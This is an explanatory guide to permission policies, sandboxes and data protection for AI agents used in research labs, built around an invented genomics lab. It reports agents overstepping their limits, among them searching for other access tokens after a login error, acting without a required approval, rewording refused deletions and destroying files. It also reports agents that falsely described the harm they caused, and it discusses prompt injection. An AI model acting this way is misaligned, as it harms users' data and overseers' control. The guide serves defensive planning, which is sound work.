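# Approval-Gated Permissions for AI Agents in Research

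## How research agents act and where permission is decided

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by repeatedly choosing actions and reading their results. Researchers use agents to edit and run analysis scripts, submit jobs to computing clusters, query scientific databases and draft write-ups. Anthropic's *Claude Science, an AI workbench for scientists, is now available* (2026) describes a typical product, which runs on a laptop or a cluster's login node, drafts a plan, submits the jobs and asks the researcher before it accesses a new resource.

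Under approval-gated permission, some of an agent's actions run at once, others wait until a person approves them, and the software refuses the rest. The permission policy is the full set of rules and limits that sorts the actions. A chatbot can do without one because its mistakes stay on the screen until somebody acts on them, but an agent can delete the wrong folder before anyone reads about it.

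### The agent loop

The model itself runs nothing. It emits a request, as Florida Atlantic University's *Harnesses & the Agent Loop* explains, and a surrounding program does the work. That program is the harness, and each request is a tool call. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, sets out the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, documents nearly the same cycle for its own agent, Claude Code. With the permission check put in its place, the loop runs like this:

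1. The harness sends the model the researcher's request, together with standing instructions, the conversation so far and a list of the tools that the model may call.
2. The model replies with a final answer or with a tool call, such as a request to list the files in a folder.
3. The harness checks the call against the permission policy. It lets the call run, refuses it, or shows an approval prompt, which is a request that a person permit or refuse that one action.
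4. The harness adds the output to the conversation and sends everything back to the model, which picks the next step.

The loop ends when the model replies without a tool call. In Anthropic's worked example, a request to fix failing tests takes four passes: the model runs the tests and gets three failures, then reads two files, then edits one of them and reruns the tests, and then reports. Larger tasks take dozens of calls, and Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds before it hands control back. If a researcher had to approve every call, approvals would take up most of their time.

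The permission check comes before the action, so the person approving it sees a request and has to guess its effect. For example, the effect of `python summarise.py` depends on the code in that file, which the model may have written a minute earlier.

A refusal does not always stop the agent. In Claude Code, a plain "No" to a permission prompt in the main conversation ends the agent's turn, but Anthropic notes that the agent keeps working if the person adds a comment to the "No". When a rule refuses a call, the harness returns the refusal to the model as the call's result. According to Anthropic, the model then typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed. The new approach may be the safer route that the researcher would have chosen, or it may be the refused action, such as a deletion, reworded so that no rule matches it.

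### A remote model, a local account

Most commercial agents run the model on the provider's servers and carry out actions elsewhere. Codex on a laptop sends requests over the internet to OpenAI (or another endpoint the user configures) and runs the resulting commands on the laptop. Anything the agent reads can be sent to the provider. The Kempner Institute's *Using Agentic AI on the Cluster*, a guide for users of a Harvard computing cluster, opens with a warning about this. Some services also carry out the actions off the researcher's machine. OpenAI's cloud version of Codex, for example, runs commands in containers that OpenAI manages.

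When the actions run locally, they run under the researcher's account, with all of its rights. To the operating system, the username is the same whether the person or the agent typed the command. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Science says that cluster jobs run as the user, with access to everything the user's account can read and write on that machine. The University of Vermont's *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing* warns its staff that Claude Code comes with no file restrictions configured. Once someone approves a prompt, the agent can reach protected university data or authentication keys on the same computer.

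User accounts accumulate access over the years, such as to folders from finished projects and to outside services with saved keys. The owner uses only a little of this access day to day and has forgotten some of the rest. An agent using the account is not limited by the owner's habits when it searches the disk for a way past an error.

### An invented project

The following lab is invented, and so are all its details. It works on a shared cluster that runs Slurm, a program that queues jobs and assigns them to machines. Users sign in at a login node, which everyone shares, and their jobs run on compute nodes. (The Kempner Institute tells users to run agents only on compute nodes, because an agent on the login node competes with every other user for the machine.) The lab keeps five things that an agent could touch:

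- **A public expression atlas.** This is 300 gigabytes of gene-activity measurements from a public archive. The lab could download it again in a day.
- **Patient sequencing reads.** A hospital supplied raw data from 212 patients under a data use agreement, a contract that names the people who may use the data and forbids the lab to pass them to anyone else.
- **Analysis code.** The scripts sit in a git repository with a copy on an outside hosting service. Git ignores the `results/` folder, which holds three weeks of computed output and has no second copy.
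- **Unpublished protein sequences.** No contract covers these 40 candidates, but the lab hopes to patent some of them and early disclosure could spoil that.
- **An electronic lab notebook.** An outside company hosts it, and the agent can read and write its entries under the researcher's login.

A postdoctoral researcher wants an agent to compare how active the genes behind the 40 candidates are in the patients and in the atlas, run the analysis on the cluster and record the result in the notebook. Her account can read everything on the list. She usually has about a dozen jobs queued or running, many with similar names.

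### Kinds of action and kinds of rule

Her request involves four kinds of action, and a permission policy has to cover each. File edits change scripts and data. Commands run programs, including Slurm's `sbatch`, which the agent uses to submit cluster jobs. Network access covers downloads, uploads and web pages. Connector calls let the agent read from or write to an outside service, such as the notebook, through a link called a connector, which often uses a shared standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP).

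Anthropic's Claude Code has a separate rule format for each kind of action, but the kinds overlap. A command can edit a file or contact a website, so a rule limiting which web pages the agent may open achieves little if the agent may also run `curl`, a standard download program, without asking.

An allow rule lets a matching action run, an ask rule holds it for approval, and a deny rule refuses it. Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and stops at the first match, even if a later rule is more specific. If a researcher denies every use of `scancel`, the command that cancels Slurm jobs, and then allows it for one job number, the agent still cannot cancel that job.

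Other tools resolve conflicts between allow and deny rules differently. In Posit Assistant, a data-analysis agent for the RStudio and Positron editors, an administrator's enforced allow rule overrides a user's deny rule, according to Posit's *Permissions & Trust*. Anyone who copies a policy from one tool to another has to check which rules take precedence in the new tool.

Many permission rules are created when a user answers a prompt. When Claude Science asks to run a cluster job, the user can approve it once, for this conversation, for this project, or everywhere. Any choice but the first creates a standing grant, an approval that also covers later actions of the same kind until it expires or someone revokes it, so a hurried click can affect how the agent behaves for months.

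An instruction in the conversation, such as "leave the patient folder alone", is weaker than any of these rules because it only influences what the model attempts, while the harness enforces the rules. When a conversation grows too long, the harness also replaces the older part with a summary, and Anthropic warns that specific early instructions may be lost.

### Authorization and containment

UT Austin's lecture *Permissions and sandboxing* reduces every permission system to two questions: what can the agent touch, and when must it ask? The first concerns containment, meaning what a program can reach once it is running. Containment usually comes from a sandbox, a set of limits on files and network access that the operating system enforces. The second question concerns authorization, meaning whether the agent may attempt an action. Codex has a separate setting for each, which OpenAI's *Agent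 approvals & security* calls the sandbox mode and the approval policy.

Authorization without containment fails when a permitted action does more than anyone expected. Suppose the lab denies the agent permission to read the patient folder but sets up no sandbox. The agent writes `summarise.py`, which opens every data file in the project, and the researcher approves the command that runs it. Anthropic states that Claude Code's deny rules on files cover its own file tools and the file commands it recognizes, but not a script that opens files itself. The script prints the first lines of each patient file, and the harness sends that output to the provider. The lab has now broken its agreement with the hospital, even though nobody attacked anything and no rule matched. A sandbox that blocked access to the folder would have stopped the script from reading those files.

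An agent can also cause harm using only the access it has been given. For example, a researcher might ask an agent to free up disk space while it runs in a sandbox that blocks network access and allows writes only inside the project. If the agent deletes `results/`, which holds three weeks of computed output, the sandbox does not stop it because the directory is inside the project. An ask rule on deletions would show the researcher the command before it runs.

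Containment also covers only some of what an agent does. Codex confines only its own shell tool, and Bolin notes that tools from MCP servers must enforce their own guardrails. Posit's sandbox applies to shell commands but not to R or Python execution, which may be most of a statistics group's work. Claude Science sends cluster jobs outside its sandbox. In these cases, only authorization and the ordinary limits of the researcher's account restrict what the agent can do.

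### Permission modes

Writing a rule for every action is impractical, so tools come with modes that determine what happens when no rule matches. The names differ between products, but most modes follow one of six patterns.

| Mode | What runs without asking a person | What happens to the rest | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Reading and read-only commands | The harness asks | Claude Code "manual"; Posit Assistant "normal" |
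| Automatic edits | The above, plus file edits inside the project | The harness asks | Claude Code "accept edits"; Codex with workspace writing and "untrusted" approvals |
| Plan | Reading and exploring | Edits wait until the user approves a plan | Claude Code "plan" |
| Automated review | Routine actions, plus whatever a reviewing model allows | The reviewing model blocks it | Claude Code "auto"; Codex "auto-review"; Posit Assistant "auto" |
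| Refuse anything not pre-approved | Read-only actions, plus whatever allow rules cover | The harness refuses | Claude Code "don't ask" |
| Bypass | Nearly everything | A few built-in checks and deny rules may remain | Claude Code "bypass permissions"; Codex "full access"; Posit Assistant "YOLO" |

The modes grouped in the bypass row differ more than those in any other row. Claude Code's and Posit's versions still enforce deny rules, while the Codex option removes both the sandbox and the approvals. The Kempner Institute tells its users not to run Claude Code's bypass mode on the cluster, because the compute nodes have internet access and Anthropic recommends the mode only for isolated machines without it.

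Claude Code used to ask the user before making most changes. Recent versions start interactive sessions in auto mode by default, where a second model allows or blocks actions in the user's place. Organizations with Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, are an exception, and their sessions start in manual mode unless someone chooses otherwise. Posit Assistant also defaults to automated review. A lab that has never discussed permissions may therefore already be letting a model approve its agents' actions.

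A mode's label does not always fully describe its behavior. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026 and found that they tended toward one of two extremes, either frequent prompts or automated review that users could barely see or control. In one test, they set a permission in the Claude chatbot to "Needs approval", and the chatbot created an email draft without asking. When they asked why, it replied that it had inferred permission from their request. The products have changed since, but users can still check a mode by trying an action that should require approval and seeing whether a prompt appears.

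### Where the harm comes from

A policy also depends on what its author expects to go wrong. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action and includes examples adapted from the company's internal incident log.

Overreach is an action beyond what the user asked for, with no attacker involved. One agent hit a login error partway through a task and began searching configuration files for other access tokens. Another tried to share a script for debugging by posting it on a public website. If the second agent had succeeded, the result could have been exfiltration, which is the movement of data to a place it is not permitted to go, by attack or by mistake. Overreach is hard to spot because each step looks like sensible problem-solving.

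In an honest mistake, the agent misjudges what its action affects. It may assume that a shared resource is a test copy, or that someone else's branch of the code is its own. In a related case from the log, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the closest name and tried to delete it. This is probably the most likely accident on the list for a researcher with a dozen similarly named jobs.

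Prompt injection is text in a file, web page or tool result that steers the agent away from its user's request. The invented lab is exposed whenever its agent reads something outsiders can write, such as a downloaded package or a notebook entry from a collaborator.

The remaining possibility is a model that pursues aims of its own. When Anthropic introduced auto mode, it wrote that it did not see this in practice, though it tests each model for it. Research on permissions mostly leaves this case out. Of the 21 proposed permission systems that Michael and Roesner reviewed, six define no threat, and most of the others assume a well-intentioned agent that can be fooled or make mistakes.

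The controls do not work equally well against all four. A rule that matches the text of a command catches the form the model usually writes. That is decent protection against a slip, but Anthropic says such a rule is not a security boundary around the program. An injected instruction can specify another form, and a model with its own aims could look for one. A single leak of the patient reads breaks a contract and is irreversible, so the lab needs to protect them with a limit that holds whatever the agent is trying to do.

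## Deciding which data the agent may read

When an agent uses a cloud model, reading a file sends its contents to the model's provider with the next request. An approval prompt that appears when the agent's code tries to contact a website comes too late to protect that file. The invented lab could block every outside host except the provider's and still disclose the data of all 212 patients.

Before the first session starts, whoever writes the policy has to decide what the agent may read. Most of the work is finding out which contracts and institutional rules apply.

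### What leaves the machine

According to *AI Coding Agents*, a guide from the University of Southern California's computing center (CARC), the agent sends what the model needs for each step, not the whole project. This includes the user's prompt, relevant file contents, edits, command output and error messages. Anthropic's *How Claude Science works with your data* also lists images, connector results and facts that the app remembers from earlier sessions. The agent can send a file it read in one step again in later steps, along with the rest of the conversation.

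The provider does not receive files that the agent never opens, or data that a program processes without printing. If a script loads all 212 patients' files and prints one average, the provider receives only the script and the average. This lets an agent work with data it does not read, but the protection is fragile. Error messages often quote the value that caused the error, and a natural next step for an agent is to print the first few rows. Smith, Roff and Brown, who write for ecologists and fisheries scientists, warn that code comments, console output and even file paths can reveal confidential information. If a lab names folders after patients, an agent that lists the folders sends those names to the provider.

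### Four steps for each dataset

The same procedure works for every dataset in a project:

1. Classify the data under the institution's own scheme.
2. Find the agreement, funder policy or law that binds it.
3. Check whether the institution's contract with the provider covers that class of data, for the exact product and account in use.
4. Choose between full access, a de-identified or synthetic copy, a model that runs on local hardware, and no agent.

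A dataset has to pass both the second and third steps. Harvard Medical School's *Guidance and tools for secure, ethical use of AI at HMS* warns that a data use agreement may forbid an AI tool even when the school has approved that tool for the data's security level.

FASRC, the group that runs Harvard's main research cluster, tells account holders that they are responsible if an agent leaks, copies or removes data in breach of an agreement.

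### Classification and the provider contract

The Kempner Institute's *Security and Compliance* lists Harvard's five data levels with examples. Level 1 is public. Level 2 is "low-risk confidential" and includes most unpublished research data and non-sensitive code. An unpublished draft script is Level 2 even though leaking it would be harmless.

By default, agents may read only Level 1 data. The Kempner Institute reports that FASRC permits generative AI tools on the cluster only for "non-sensitive, public data". The institute tells users not to give a cloud agent access to data above that level unless their school already has a contract with the provider. An agent may read public repositories and made-up data, but a doctoral student needs her school to confirm that her account covers her own unfinished analysis before an agent reads it. Harvard University's *Generative Artificial Intelligence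 (AI) Guidelines* set the same limit for publicly available AI tools across the university.

A contract can greatly change which data a model is allowed to read. The Medical School has approved its own Claude, ChatGPT Edu and Copilot accounts for Level 3 data, so two parts of one university can allow the same model to read quite different data.

| Harvard level | Examples | Cloud agents on the FASRC cluster | AI tools at the Medical School |
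|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Published papers, open datasets | Allowed | Claude, ChatGPT Edu, Copilot |
| 2 | Most unpublished data and code | Only under a school's contract | The same tools |
| 3 | Many types of personal data | The cluster may not hold this data | The same tools, except Copilot in meetings |
| 4 | Health records and other regulated data | The cluster may not hold this data | Special-request tools only |
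| 5 | The most tightly controlled data | The cluster may not hold this data | None |

Other universities classify data differently. Stanford University's *Risk Classifications* puts most research data in its Low Risk class, apart from regulated data such as health information. A researcher who moves between the two universities has to classify her data again.

Which data an agent may read depends on the type of account as much as the product. University of Idaho's *Development using AI tools* clears free and Pro Claude accounts for low-risk data only, and enterprise accounts reached through the university's sign-in for moderate-risk data as well. FASRC says that using a personal account or personal API key for work on its cluster violates Harvard policy. A student who signs in with her own subscription is not covered by the university's contract, even though the screen looks the same.

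Legal coverage for health data can also differ between products from the same company. HIPAA requires a business associate agreement before a company handles health information for a hospital or similar body. Anthropic has such an agreement, but it does not cover Claude Science, and Anthropic tells customers to keep protected health information out of the app. In organizations set up for HIPAA, Anthropic turns off several Claude Science features by default, including connections to clusters and the app's memory. These defaults limit how data can move, but the agreement still does not cover patient data in the app.

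### What funders and data providers forbid

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) releases some human data only to approved researchers for approved projects. Its notice *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (March 28, 2025) applies the existing terms for this controlled-access data to AI. Researchers may not share the data, or anything derived from it, with a person or organization not listed in their access request unless NIH approves in writing. Under the notice, sharing the data with "public generative AI tools" through prompts breaks this rule.

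Even if a university contract means that a tool is no longer public, its provider is still an organization that the access request does not name, so the lab should get NIH's answer in writing before using the tool. Stony Brook University's *Working with NIH Controlled-Access Data* tells researchers to contact its research security office before they move such data to another computing environment, and researchers elsewhere could start with a similar office. NIH also treats a generative model trained on the data as derived data. If an agent trains one, the researcher may share it only with collaborators who are also approved users, and must delete it when the project closes.

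UK Biobank holds health and genetic data on half a million volunteers. Its *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) applications and models* also forbids researchers to let participant-level data be "incorporated" into a publicly available generative model, "however inadvertently". The word "incorporated" leaves some room for dispute, since a provider may process a prompt without training on it. UK Biobank's general terms leave less room, because they forbid sharing participant-level data with unauthorized third parties, directly or indirectly.

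Data can also leak through code repositories, which agents often write to. UK Biobank's *Policy for use of third-party code-sharing repositories* gave researchers until April 30, 2026 to check their old repositories for participant data and register their public accounts. Since then, they have had to run the organization's audit tool on new files before posting code to GitHub. Penalties include permanent bans. UK Biobank searches the main hosting sites daily, first scanning for participant ID patterns and then using AI agents to examine each suspect repository.

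UK Biobank's *Oversight Committee Report* (2026) followed the discovery that someone had taken de-identified participant data off its cloud platform and listed it for sale on a consumer website. UK Biobank now plans to block all downloads of participant-level data from the platform. Once it does, an agent on a lab's own machines should have no such data to read, provided the lab has also deleted its old copies.

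Researchers who use MIMIC, a widely used collection of hospital records, sign an agreement that prohibits giving third parties access to the data. PhysioNet's *Use of MIMIC Data with Large Language Models and Online Services* (2025) says this includes sending the data through an API, the interface through which an agent reaches a cloud model. The NBER, a US economics research organization, tells its researchers not to use restricted data with AI tools unless the data provider explicitly permits it.

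Secure research environments, which let researchers analyze sensitive records without taking them away, go further. The NBER allows no AI tools in its environment for data on aging. UK LLC links health and other records to long-running British population studies. Under a policy updated on May 21, 2026, researchers may not bring any pre-trained model into its environment or take any model out, which rules out local models as well as cloud ones. UK LLC expects to loosen the policy as it learns more about the risks. DARE UK, a research program on secure data environments, notes that AI tools are becoming part of ordinary research software such as VS Code and RStudio, so an administrator who wants to keep agents out has to check the editors too.

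Old agreements may not reflect current terms. NIH proposed a single policy for its controlled-access data in December 2025, and the UK Department of Health and Social Care issued new guidance, *Safeguarding UK human genomic data*, in July 2026. When a lab starts using an agent, it should read the terms then in force, even if it signed for the data years ago.

### What the provider keeps

Providers store conversations for different periods, depending on the account. Aalto University's *AI Agents on HPC*, a guide for users of a Finnish cluster, lists periods from 30 days for OpenAI to as much as five years for Claude. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* says the company uses sessions from Free, Pro and Max accounts, including Claude Code sessions, to improve its models if the user allows it, and may also use conversations that its safety systems flag. Anthropic's commercial terms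 for Team and Enterprise customers bar it from training on their content unless the organization opts in.

Some institutions negotiate zero data retention, under which the provider does not keep prompts and outputs after answering. Since June 9, 2026, however, Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* has required 30 days' retention for Mythos-class models and any later models the company designates. Anthropic says it needs the data because some misuse is visible only across many requests, such as hundreds of slight variations on one forbidden prompt. Staff can read the stored text only through a logged process, for example after an automated flag. An organization with zero retention has to turn retention on before it can use these models.

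A change of model can therefore put a project in breach. PhysioNet requires that outside language model services retain no MIMIC data. A lab that met this condition through a zero-retention contract would violate it by switching to a covered model. Zero retention must also cover the product the lab uses. Anthropic offers it for Claude Code but not for Claude Science.

Copies build up in other places too. Claude Code saves its conversations in the user's home directory on the cluster, so anything the agent printed from a restricted folder has a second copy outside that folder. Enterprise customers that turn on Anthropic's compliance records get transcripts of Claude Science sessions, which they keep for six years by default. Claude Code sometimes asks users to share a transcript as feedback. If the user agrees, Anthropic removes recognizable keys but uploads file contents unchanged and keeps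 them for up to six months.

Short retention limits the damage from a later break-in at the provider. But if an agreement forbids passing data to anyone else, the lab violates it when the provider receives the file, however soon the provider deletes it.

### Copies, synthetic data and local models

Removing names from a dataset often eases restrictions less than researchers hope. It helps only if the agreement or the classification scheme treats the de-identified copy differently from the original. UK Biobank's restrictions, for example, apply to data that is already de-identified.

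Synthetic data is invented data with the same structure as real data. Aalto University advises researchers never to process sensitive data through an agent and to use synthetic data instead. UK Biobank allows researchers to generate it from published summary statistics, or by simulation that needs no individual records, but does not accept real values with shuffled participant IDs. Asking a cloud agent to "make a fake version of this file" exposes the real data, because the agent has to read the file.

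The researcher describes the data format to the agent (the column names, units, and plausible ranges) and has it write a script that generates synthetic files in that format. The agent then builds and debugs the analysis on those files. The researcher runs the finished analysis on the real data in a separate terminal and checks the output before sharing any of it with the agent.

The weak point is the run on real data. Real files have missing fields and odd characters that nobody thought to simulate, so the script will probably crash, and pasting the error message into the conversation may disclose a patient's record. It is safer to describe the fault in general terms and add the same fault to the synthetic files. This takes time, perhaps a lot if the dataset is messy.

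Using a local model avoids sending data to a provider. The Kempner Institute's *HPC Agentic Recipes* explains how to run open-weight models, whose trained parameters can be downloaded, on the cluster's own processors. Claude Code can use such a model instead of Anthropic's, which keeps the prompts on the cluster. The Ohio Supercomputer Center's *HOWTO* describes a similar setup.

The drawback is that these models need GPUs, the type of processor that runs them. One of the Kempner Institute's recommended models needs a single GPU. The one with the highest published coding scores among its featured models needs 16, the most that one user may hold at once on the relevant machines. The model occupies its GPUs even when nobody is using it, so the institute recommends that a lab share one copy. Claude Code's built-in web search does not work with these models, although file edits and commands do.

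Researchers who run the model locally may still not be allowed to use the data. FASRC's guidance covers both local and cloud models, so Harvard researchers have to check before they use Level 2 data with either. The University of Idaho approves a local model only for data up to the risk level in the security plan of the system it runs on. An agent with a local model can also send data out through its own code or a connector, which the provider contract does not prevent.

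### Blocking reads

Most tools let an agent read files without approval, even in manual mode. A read changes nothing on the disk, and an agent may open many files before it edits one, so a prompt for each would be tiresome. But a read can still disclose restricted data, so the agent's access to that data needs to be blocked in advance.

The simplest way to keep an agent from reading sensitive data is to store the data outside the folders it can access. UK Biobank's *Repository Management Best Practices for Sensitive Data* advises researchers to keep input data and passwords outside the code folder and to clear saved outputs from notebooks. The advice is meant to prevent accidental uploads, but it also means that an agent confined to the code folder finds nothing sensitive there. But Aalto University points out that choosing a project directory does not necessarily stop an agent from reading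 the home directory, and suggests using a container or virtual machine that exposes only the folders the project needs.

If restricted files must remain accessible to the account Claude Code runs under, the lab has to list their folder in both a `Read()` deny rule and the sandbox's `denyRead` setting. The deny rule does not block scripts that open files themselves, and the University of Vermont points out that the sandbox does not govern the agent's built-in Read tool.

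Users cannot reverse a deny rule that an administrator sets centrally, but they can reopen a folder that the administrator closed in the sandbox settings, because sandbox settings from different sources merge and `allowRead` overrides `denyRead`. The sandbox also does not run on native Windows, and Purdue RCAC, another university computing center, warns that agent sandboxes are often unavailable on shared cluster nodes. Aalto University's advice to test what is actually blocked is worth following here, using a dummy file in the restricted folder.

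Passwords and keys should be treated like restricted data, because one stolen key can give access to several other systems. USC CARC's configuration for Claude Code and Codex blocks the agent from reading private SSH keys, which are used to connect to other machines, and requires the user's approval before the agent reads other credential files.

Blocking the agent's access to private data also makes prompt injection less dangerous. Harvard University's *Best Practices* says that the riskiest agent has private data, reads untrusted content and can send data out, and advises removing at least one of these. Researchers usually need the agent to read papers and web pages, so the private data is often the easiest to remove.

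### What Claude Science's sandbox still lets code read

Claude Science keeps a folder permission in force across all sessions in a project. Its sandbox is designed to keep the agent's code out of the rest of the home directory. Outside the home directory, the limits depend on the operating system, as Anthropic documents:

| System | What the agent's code can read without a grant |
|---|---|
| macOS | Most places the account can read, including shared folders and the readable parts of other users' home folders. Drives under `/Volumes` are off limits, but drives mounted elsewhere outside the home directory may not be |
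| Linux | System directories and a fixed set of configuration files |
| Windows | Folders that Windows opens to every sandboxed app, and the environment variables saved for the account |

Aalto University gives the common advice to keep keys in environment variables or in the agent's own secret store. But Anthropic warns Claude Science users on Windows not to save keys as environment variables for their account, because the agent's code can read them.

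On every system, code in one project can read the finished outputs of the user's other projects, along with saved tool results that may include copies of old messages. If a researcher analyzes patient data in one project and public data in another, code in the public-data project can read the finished outputs of the patient-data project. Anthropic says the read limits "aren't a guarantee" and tells users not to rely on the sandbox alone to protect sensitive files. The sandbox does not cover cluster jobs.

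### Sorting the lab's data

Suppose the invented lab's university uses Harvard's levels and has a contract that covers Claude Code for Level 2 data. The `results/` folder needs its own line because some of its contents come from the patients.

| Data | What decides the matter | What the agent may read |
|---|---|---|
| Public expression atlas | The archive's terms of use | Everything |
| Patient sequencing reads | The hospital's agreement | Nothing; it gets simulated reads |
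| Analysis code | The university's contract | All scripts, once someone has checked them for keys and patient details |
| `results/` | The hospital's agreement, for output from patient data | Output from the atlas only, in a folder of its own |
| Unpublished protein sequences | The lab's patent plans | The names of the 40 genes, without the sequences |
| Electronic lab notebook | The hospital's agreement and the rules on other projects' data | No existing entries; it may write new ones |

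The patient reads are the clearest case of data the agent may not access, because the hospital's agreement does not name the provider. The university's contract does not change that. A deny rule would be too weak, because cluster jobs run with the researcher's full access. The lab therefore moves the reads to a secure environment with a separate login, which the account running the agent cannot open. The hospital might allow a local model there, but the lab would have to ask.

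The contract permits the agent to read the protein sequences because they are Level 2 and no outside agreement covers them. But the agent's task is to compare gene activity, which requires only the gene names, so the lab chooses to withhold the sequences. The names still reveal some information, and a more cautious lab would use a local model for this step.

The postdoctoral researcher can still use the agent for most of her request. The agent writes the analysis, tests it on simulated reads and runs it on the atlas. She runs it on the patient data herself in the secure environment. If the hospital confirms in writing that the agreement doesn't cover group averages, she gives those to the agent for the final comparison. Otherwise, she makes the comparison and writes the notebook entry herself.

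## Protecting files from unwanted changes

An agent that reads only the files it is permitted to read can still damage them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dating from February 2024 to March 2026. Most (205) came from GitHub issue pages, where users report software faults, and the rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and a US government database of security flaws. The paper excludes duplicates and cases where the user had asked for the destructive action. Of the reports, 158 describe confirmed harm, 49 demonstrate an attack, and 83 describe a flaw without showing that it caused harm.

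The team then examined the 207 reports of harm or attack. Each row's percentages exclude reports that lacked the relevant information.

| Question | Findings |
|---|---|
| What did the agent do? | Overwrote files 44%, deleted them 39%, leaked secrets 17% |
| Did the harm reach outside the project? | Yes in 42%: system files 15%, the user's other files 14%, secrets 13% |
| How did the agent react? | Carried on as if nothing had happened 68%, admitted the harm 21%, gave a false account 11% |
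| When did the user notice? | At once 83%, later 10%, never 8% |
| Could the user recover? | Easily 31%, with a lot of work 29%, only in part 17%, not at all 23% |

In 40% of the cases where the outcome is known, the user lost something for good. Overwriting was slightly more common than deletion. It includes emptying a file, replacing code with a placeholder, and replacing real data with generated data. In one case, a user asked Codex to read a folder, and it overwrote a research document with summaries. In another, Claude Code deleted 11 hours of output from an image-recognition model and restarted the job while the user was asleep.

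These reports are a good guide to what can go wrong, but they cannot show how often agents damage files, because nobody knows how many sessions went well. Claude Code accounts for 97 reports and Codex for 61, but that may only reflect how many people use each product and where they complain. People also tend to post about dramatic losses, such as a wiped drive, and may never notice a changed threshold in an analysis script, so the collection probably understates less obvious damage.

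A lab can deal with most of these risks before it writes any approval rules. It should first make its original files read-only, then restrict the agent's writes to a working folder, then make sure it can restore that folder's contents. After that, it can decide which changes require an approval prompt. A lab that starts with prompts depends on someone spotting every mistake just by reading the commands.

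### Read-only originals

An original is a file that the lab cannot regenerate or would struggle to replace, such as raw instrument data or hand-assigned labels. Analyses don't need to change these files. In one of the 290 reports, an agent modified a script so that it deleted 50 voice samples, which the user had spent seven sessions selecting. If the samples had been read-only, the script would have stopped with an error.

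The usual way to protect a file on a Unix system is to remove its write permission with `chmod`. This prevents accidental edits, but the agent runs under the owner's account and can restore the permission. NSF NCAR's *Using Agentic Coding Assistants*, a guide from a US atmospheric research center, tells users to watch for agents that loosen permissions to "make something work". Anyone who can write to a folder can also delete the files in it, even read-only ones, so the folder needs protection too.

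A container gives stronger protection because it can make a folder read-only for the agent even if the researcher's account can write to it. Cluster jobs may still run outside the container. To protect the originals from those jobs too, a different account has to own the files, so that the researcher's account can only read them.

### A working folder

NSF NCAR advises users to confine an agent to one project directory, rather than their whole home directory or a space they share with colleagues. This should prevent much of the harm in the reports, since 42% of it reached outside the project.

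But some legitimate work needs files elsewhere. Package managers write to shared directories, and many programs read settings from the home directory. In 41 of the 290 reports, Zhong and colleagues found that the sandbox didn't suit the work, for example because it blocked a test suite or access to a GPU. Opening only the folder that the task needs is safer than turning the protection off. One user of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, switched off delete protection so that the agent could clean up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

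Links between folders can also let an agent reach files outside the folder it is confined to. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* concerns a type of link that makes a folder elsewhere on the disk look like part of the current one. Labs often link a large dataset into several projects to avoid storing it twice, and a program that follows such a link while deleting one project may delete the dataset too. Claude Code's automatic-edits mode checks where a link leads before it approves a write. It is still worth listing a project's links before the first session and making sure their targets are read-only.

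### Git, snapshots, backups and checksums

Confinement leaves the working folder itself exposed, so the lab needs a way to restore it. No single method covers everything.

| Method | What it can restore | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Git | Committed versions of the files it tracks | Uncommitted edits, ignored files and usually large data |
| The harness's undo command | Edits made with the agent's own file tools | Often, changes made by commands and scripts |
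| Filesystem snapshots | The whole folder as it was, including ignored files | Changes since the last snapshot, and failure of the storage |
| Backups on separate storage | Whatever the backup includes, even after a disk failure | Changes since the last backup |
| Checksums | Nothing, but they show which files changed | Whether a change was correct |

Git is the most convenient method for scripts, because restoring a committed version takes one command. But it keeps its history in an ordinary folder, `.git`, which the agent can delete. In one report, Claude Code ran a delete command in a project's top folder instead of a subfolder, destroying `.git` and at least 76 commits that existed nowhere else. Pushing commits to a separate server before each session prevents this loss, provided the agent cannot rewrite the copy there. LUMI's *AI agent guide* suggests that users of the European supercomputer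 ask the agent which git commands to run, run them themselves, and avoid giving it git credentials.

A harness's undo command may not reverse every change an agent makes. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes OpenDev, a harness that saves each file's contents before an edit. These copies miss changes made by shell commands, so OpenDev also records the project in a second, hidden git repository after every step that modifies files. Git skips ignored files by default, so a hidden repository can still miss a folder like the lab's `results/`.

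Some systems copy the files before each risky command and restore them if the command fails. *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (2025) describes a design that discards the copy if the command finishes without an error. Deleting the wrong folder normally causes no error, so the system discards the copy the user needs to recover it. The system should keep the copy until someone has looked at the result.

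Filesystem snapshots, available in systems such as ZFS and Btrfs, record a whole folder or disk at one moment. They include ignored files and large data, but they mix the agent's changes with everyone else's. Rolling back a shared folder could erase a colleague's work, so restoring only the damaged files from the snapshot is usually better. *Returning to Development States* (2026) concludes that simpler records are often enough for work that consists of ordinary files. Capturing the agent's entire environment is more useful when the work involves a database, a running service or installed software.

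The storage where research agents do most of their work is often not backed up. LUMI does not back up any of its filesystems. NSF NCAR backs up its home directory, but that space is small, and the center tells agents to write large outputs to scratch or work space instead. Clusters often do not back up scratch, which is fast temporary storage. An agent that follows good cluster practice may therefore store three weeks of results with no second copy.

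Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* describes the case of William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago. Baude asked Claude to renumber pages, and it deleted his current syllabus and a year of lecture notes. He recovered them through Dropbox. Synced folders usually copy deletions too, so recovering files this way depends on how long the service keeps deleted files. It also helps to open a few files in any backup to check that their contents were saved. In another of the 290 reports, an agent copied 110 legal documents that were only empty placeholders for files in cloud storage, then deleted the originals.

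A checksum is a short code that a program computes from a file's contents. Changing even one character almost certainly changes the code. The lab can save a list of checksums for its original files, then recompute them after a session and compare them with the list. The lab has to keep the list where the agent cannot write, since a script that alters the data could also regenerate the list.

### Which changes need a prompt

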